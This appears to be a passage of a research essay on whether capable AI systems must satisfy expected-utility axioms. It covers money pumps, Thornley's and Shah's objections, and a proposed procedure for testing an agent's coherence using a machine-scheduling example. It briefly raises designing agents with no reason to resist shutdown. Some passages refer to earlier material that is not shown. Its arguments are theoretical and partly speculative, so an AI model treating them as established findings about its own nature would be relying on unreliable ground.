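Today's language models pass some tests of coherence and fail others. Several researchers have argued that more capable AI systems will have to be more coherent, because an incoherent agent loses things it wants. Omohundro (2008) predicted that self-improving systems will tend to represent their goals as utility functions and approximate rational economic behaviour, unless their designers work against this.

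Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, starts with a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. Someone then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, for free. The diner accepts both offers and ends up with the original slice, a penny poorer.

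In another of Yudkowsky's examples, which involves no trader, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one life, but turns down a dialysis machine that would save three for $100,000, he could have saved more lives with the same money. As long as each option is small compared with the budget, he avoids such waste only if his purchases fit a single price per life. Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful AI will look to us as though it has consistent utilities, because any remaining waste will be too subtle for us to notice.

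Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, breaks this kind of argument into three claims:

- A series of trades can inflict a guaranteed loss on any agent that violates one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- AI systems roughly as capable as people won't be open to such losses.
- Knowing that a system behaves like an expected utility maximiser helps us predict what it will do.

If every violation of the four axioms exposes an agent to a loss, and capable systems are not exposed to such losses, then capable systems satisfy the axioms and behave as if they maximise expected utility.

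### From axioms to losses

The claim about guaranteed losses is too strong for independence, since an agent that violates it can avoid such losses by keeping to its plans. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley argues more broadly that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to choose a strategy that is worse for them than another they could have followed. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects axioms to a utility function and doesn't involve trades.

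People do make the mistake Thornley describes. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro, says the theorem shows that any way of deciding other than maximising expected utility is exploitable. But it denies that the theorem directly implies that an AI will be driven to maximise expected utility, partly because real agents can only be approximately rational.

Showing that violating an axiom leads to a loss takes a separate money-pump argument, and Thornley thinks the one for completeness fails. The agent that might swap 3000 for a gamble, and then the gamble for 2990, can protect itself by never choosing anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down, so it refuses 2990 after giving up 3000. This rule prevents the loss but violates separability, because an agent that held the same gamble and had never turned down 3000 could accept 2990. Anyone who rejects resolute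 choice for ignoring separability should object to this rule too. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how AI systems behave.

One commenter on Thornley's post *There are no coherence theorems* objects to his definition of a coherence theorem. The commenter reads Yudkowsky as claiming only that an agent that avoids some form of self-defeating behaviour can be viewed as having a matching form of consistency. That reading may justify the word "theorem", but anyone who applies the result to AI still has to say which forms of self-defeating behaviour an AI will avoid, and why. Another commenter finds completeness reasonable and wants to see a concrete, useful system that lacks it. One candidate is an agent trained to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent would have no reason to resist an early shutdown.

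Bales considers continuity the weakest point, because nobody has found a money pump for it. An agent that can't accept any chance of some terrible outcome will pay a penny to avoid a risk of it, whether that risk is 10%, 0.01% or smaller. Each payment buys a real reduction in risk, so the agent suffers no guaranteed loss, though the payments may look foolish. Bales imagines an AI designed to promote wellbeing that counts the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would violate continuity, but it isn't obvious that an adversary could profit from this. Someone could promise it an infinite benefit for £100, but the AI would have to consider whether the person was lying and whether the money could do more elsewhere.

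### Utility functions over whole histories

The researcher Rohin Shah accepts that capable agents may look like expected utility maximisers, but he argues that we learn little from this. He points out that a utility function can score the complete history of what an agent observes and does, giving one point for every step at which the agent does what it was in fact going to do and none for any other action. Whatever the agent does, it gets the highest possible score. Even a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function of this kind, though it isn't pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense.

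The diner's choices can also count as coherent in this way, because the diner may simply like histories that contain three swaps. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between satisfying the axioms and pursuing goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that an agent isn't coherent just because someone can describe it as coherent, so the pressure on it to become coherent remains.

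Another reply is that training scores an AI on results and so would remove a taste for going in circles. This is plausible, but it adds the premise that Shah thinks is missing, that the agent cares about results and not about which actions it takes. That premise doesn't follow from the axioms, so evidence for it has to come from how developers trained the system and how the system behaves.

Shah's construction also can't predict an agent's behavior, because an observer can assign the scores only after learning what the agent would do in every situation. The observer can fix this by deciding what counts as an outcome before seeing the choices, and then checking whether one utility function over those outcomes fits every choice.

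### Does training remove exploitable preferences?

Bales sets out reasons to think that AI development will make systems less open to guaranteed losses. Developers work hard to make systems capable, economic incentives favour the more capable ones, and AI itself will probably help to build their successors. If openness to guaranteed losses makes a system less capable, all three pressures should reduce it.

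He doubts that it would remove the problem completely. Companies also face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, although each member may have consistent preferences. Presumably boards keep voting because circular preferences rarely do them much harm or because voting has other benefits.

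An exploitable preference also does little harm unless someone knows about it, wants to take advantage of it and can offer the right trades. Such a person can often find an easier method, such as fraud, that works even if the system satisfies the axioms. A developer might therefore gain more by teaching a system about financial markets than by making its preferences satisfy the axioms. If a system distinguishes enough possible states of the world, no computer can do the work needed to maximise expected utility exactly, although the system may be able to approximate it. However, Bales notes that an adversary who obtained an AI's source code might find some kinds of exploitation easier.

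These considerations suggest that coherence will be uneven. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, so waste lowers its reward whether or not a trader causes it. An agent that keeps paying twice for the same thing during training should learn to stop. But it may not apply this lesson in situations that never came up in training, and the small Qwen model that named higher prices for buying than for selling had probably never lost anything by doing so. Penalising losses also doesn't favour independence itself, since a resolute agent that violates independence avoids the losses too.

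### Answers, episodes and policies

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to an agent's preferences at a single moment, between lotteries whose odds it knows. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps over several days, and thousands of copies may run at once. An evaluator can look for coherence in a single answer, in an episode (one complete attempt at a task), or in the policy. The policy is the rule, fixed by training, that determines how likely the agent is to take each action after anything it might observe.

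The verdict can depend on whether the evaluator examines a single episode or the policy across episodes. Suppose a company runs two copies of a model, and differences in the wording of their instructions make one copy cautious and the other bold. The cautious copy will sell an 80% chance of 4000 for 2900, while the bold copy will pay 3100 for it. Each copy may maximise expected utility throughout its own episode. But a trader who buys the gamble from the cautious copy and sells it to the bold one makes 200, and the company is left with the same gamble and 200 less. Testing a single episode would not reveal this fault, because it lies in the policy.

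A single answer can also look incoherent when the episode and the policy are not. In reinforcement learning, the return of an episode is the total reward the agent collects in it. For a policy that could lead to the histories h₁, h₂, … with returns R(h₁), R(h₂), …, the expected return is

P(h₁)·R(h₁) + P(h₂)·R(h₂) + …

where the policy and the environment together determine the probabilities. This has the same form as expected utility, with whole histories as the outcomes. A policy that really maximises it therefore satisfies independence for lotteries over whole histories. Its choices between lotteries over part of a history may still violate the axiom if the agent has to do something else before those lotteries are resolved.

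### Reserving machines before the job is approved

Imagine an agent that schedules computing work for a research team. It can submit a small job, which the manager always approves, or a large one, which the manager approves 80% of the time. It can also reserve machines for 4 points, which it doesn't get back if the job never runs. The small job earns 13 points on reserved machines and 5 on whatever machines happen to be free. The large job earns 14 and 7. After subtracting the fee, the returns are as follows:

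| | Small job runs | Large job runs | No job runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves machines | 9 | 10 | −4 |
| Doesn't reserve | 5 | 7 | 0 |

On an ordinary day, the agent has to decide whether to reserve machines before it hears from the manager. If it submits the small job, it should reserve them and earn 9. If it submits the large job, it should also reserve them, for an expected return of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2. So it submits the small job.

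On another day, there is a 75% chance that head office will freeze spending and cancel whichever job the agent has submitted. The best choice now depends on when the agent has to reserve:

| Deadline for reserving | Expected return, small job | Expected return, large job | Job submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent learns about the freeze | 1.25 | 1.40 | Large |
| After that, but before the manager decides | 2.25 | 1.80 | Small |
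| After the manager decides | 2.25 | 2.00 | Small |

With the earliest deadline, the agent switches from the small job to the large one when a freeze is likely. Like the agent deciding on the van, it shows the common ratio effect while maximising its expected return.

Training away the apparent inconsistency would make the agent worse at its work. An agent that always submits the small job loses an average of 0.15 points on the day when a freeze is likely, and one that always submits the large job loses 1.8 on the ordinary day.

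### A procedure for an evaluator

The following procedure is a proposal drawn from the theory of choice over time and the experiments on people. It is not an established test.

1. State in advance which differences between outcomes count. For the scheduling agent, these might be which job ran, on which machines and at what cost, but not whether the agent had turned down a safer job.
2. Fix when the agent chooses relative to each chance event, and when it learns each result.
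3. List the decisions it still has to make before then. Thinking belongs on the list if it uses up time or money.
4. Pose the same problem in all five forms, first with nothing else to decide and then with the usual decisions restored.
5. Repeat each form many times in new sessions, with the options in both orders and the question in several wordings.

Judging whether a person's choices are coherent requires deciding which differences between outcomes count, and that takes a judgment about what it is reasonable to care about. When an AI agent does a job for a person or company, the evaluator can count the differences that they have reason to care about. The test then measures whether the agent serves their ends coherently. The agent may have other preferences, which the test could miss if they depend on differences the evaluator left out.

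The five forms are easy to build for the scheduling agent. In (a), a freeze is impossible. In (b), the agent picks a job after learning that there was no freeze, and in (c), it must commit to one before finding out. In (d), it chooses between two packages, each with a 25% chance of no freeze, followed by the manager's decision. In (e), it sees only the final odds, 25% for the small job and 20% for the large one.

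In the version where the agent has nothing else to decide, the evaluator can provide the machines automatically. The evaluator then needs to adjust the returns until the agent only slightly prefers the small job in (a), because an agent with a strong preference will probably give the same answer in every form. The jobs should also actually run, at least in a simulation that resembles the agent's normal work, since models' rankings of imaginary outcomes have predicted their effort poorly.

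Parts of this testing are much easier with an AI agent than with people, because the agent can be copied. For form (b), an evaluator can save the agent's state just after it escapes the freeze and run many copies from there, so elimination doesn't shrink the sample. One copy can state a plan at the start while another faces the choice without having stated one, so a commitment to the stated plan can't affect the choice. Testing an agent that keeps notes between sessions takes more care, because it could learn from them that the freeze never seems to happen.

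With 1,000 independent runs of each form, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two forms is at most about 4.4 percentage points. But a difference isn't enough to show a violation, because logistic errors alone can bring the agent's choices closer to an even split in (c) than in (b). The evaluator should therefore look for a change in the majority choice separately for each wording and order, since pooling them would bring back the problem of mixed populations.

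| Forms in which the agent mostly takes the safer option | Further evidence | Diagnosis this allows |
|---|---|---|
| (a) and (b) | The pattern remains with nothing else to decide, and the agent pays avoidable fees in trades announced in advance | Exploitable inconsistency |
| (a) and (b) | The pattern disappears when the other decision is removed or comes after the chance events | Induced preference |
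| (a) only | The agent plans to take the riskier option in (b) and does so | Resolute policy |
| (a) to (d) | With nothing else to decide, the choice changes with the number of draws | Taste for timing |
| No stable pattern | Choices drift towards an even split, or the majority depends on order or wording | Noise or an effect of the question |

An agent that would pay the trader twice can give the same answers in all five forms as an agent with machines to reserve, so the evaluator has to remove the other decisions. The evaluator should also include an offer to cancel a free right for a fee among the announced trades, to catch sophisticated agents as well as naive ones.

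A switch between (d) and (e) could also mean that the agent multiplied the probabilities incorrectly. The evaluator can check this by asking a separate copy for the final odds in (d). The five forms won't reveal some preferences about timing, because a Kreps–Porteus agent responds to the date of a draw and not to the number of stages. To find those preferences, the evaluator has to move the draw to another day while keeping everything else the same, including what the agent can do with the result.
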